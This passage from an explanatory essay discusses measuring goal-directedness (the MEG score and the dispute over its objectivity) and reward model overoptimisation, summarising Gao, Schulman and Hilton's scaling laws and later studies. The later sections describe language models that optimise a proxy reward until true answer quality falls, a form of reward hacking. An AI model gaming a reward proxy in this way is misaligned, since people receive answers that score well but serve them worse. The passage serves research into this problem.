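Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict features of the grid from the model's internal activity. They could reconstruct a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several steps ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal information. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the wider layout and more about the next step.

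Suppose the goal is to the right, but the model's internal map places it to the left. A step to the left is then a mistake on the real grid, but it fits the model's map. A purely behavioural measure would score this step the same as a random one.

### The dispute over objectivity

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and whoever builds the model has to decide what counts as a goal.

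Some of their examples concern goals that no action can affect. A mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering about if the maze contains no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in both cases because all actions have the same expected utility, so the fitted policy is random. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 here means only that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, which the mouse may still have.

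The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. These descriptions can all fit the same run through the maze.

Suppose a maze has Cheddar in one arm and Brie in the other, and a mouse always goes to the Cheddar. The mouse's MEG is 1 bit for the goal "get Cheddar" but 0 for the goal "get any cheese", because both arms satisfy the second goal equally well. Both scores are correct, since they concern different goals. Anyone who uses the same goal, actions and baseline will calculate the same score, and because the goal is stated, anyone who disagrees with it can propose another.

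This makes the judgement explicit, but it doesn't show which goal the mouse really has. If every maze contains only Cheddar, both goals give 1 bit, and we need a maze with Brie to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues accept a similar limit for MEG, which they describe as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. They warn that a low score may just mean that someone chose the wrong variables.

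Rajcic and Søgaard also object that agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Even when the goal and baseline are stated, we have to assume how the mice reason about each other to calculate a score, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

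### Selecting on an imperfect stand-in

Even with an agreed goal, an agent may select for something slightly different. For example, companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. An answer can get a high score from the reward model even if people wouldn't like it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model selects too strongly for a predicted score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, using up to 90,000 comparisons between answers. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores, either by best-of-*N* selection or by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

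The true score first rose and then fell as the model's answers moved further from those it gave at the start. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, in units of 1.44 bits, the curve for best-of-*N* selection is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The true score starts at 0, and the fitted numbers α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the β in MEG). For best-of-*N* selection, the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when the model uses the proxy to pick the best of about 147 answers. The score drops to 0.66 with 60,000 answers and to 0, no better than picking an answer at random, with about 24 million.

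Optimisation power measured by the proxy's ranking keeps rising with the number of answers. It averages 8.0 bits for the best of 147 answers and 16.7 bits for the best of 60,000. But in this example, people would prefer the answer chosen from 147.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the true scores for up to 60,000. α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed higher true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

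Random errors in the proxy can explain why the true score rises more slowly than the proxy's, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, the true score then rises half as much as the proxy's. For it to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by becoming much larger for unusual answers.

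The KL divergence can't serve as a common measure of optimisation for reinforcement learning and best-of-*N* selection. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-*N* did for a similar gain in the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues note that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving the answers. A small but well-aimed change can also have a large effect.

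Some later methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that too much training makes these models worse as well. The logarithmic curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred these models' answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results do not show that the logarithmic formula is the best one.

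*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how selecting on an imperfect proxy limits the true reward that a model can achieve. It defines overoptimisation strictly, as only those cases where a higher proxy score means a lower true one, so the slower gains from random noise would not count. The paper also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many more comparisons would move the peak to a given number of bits.
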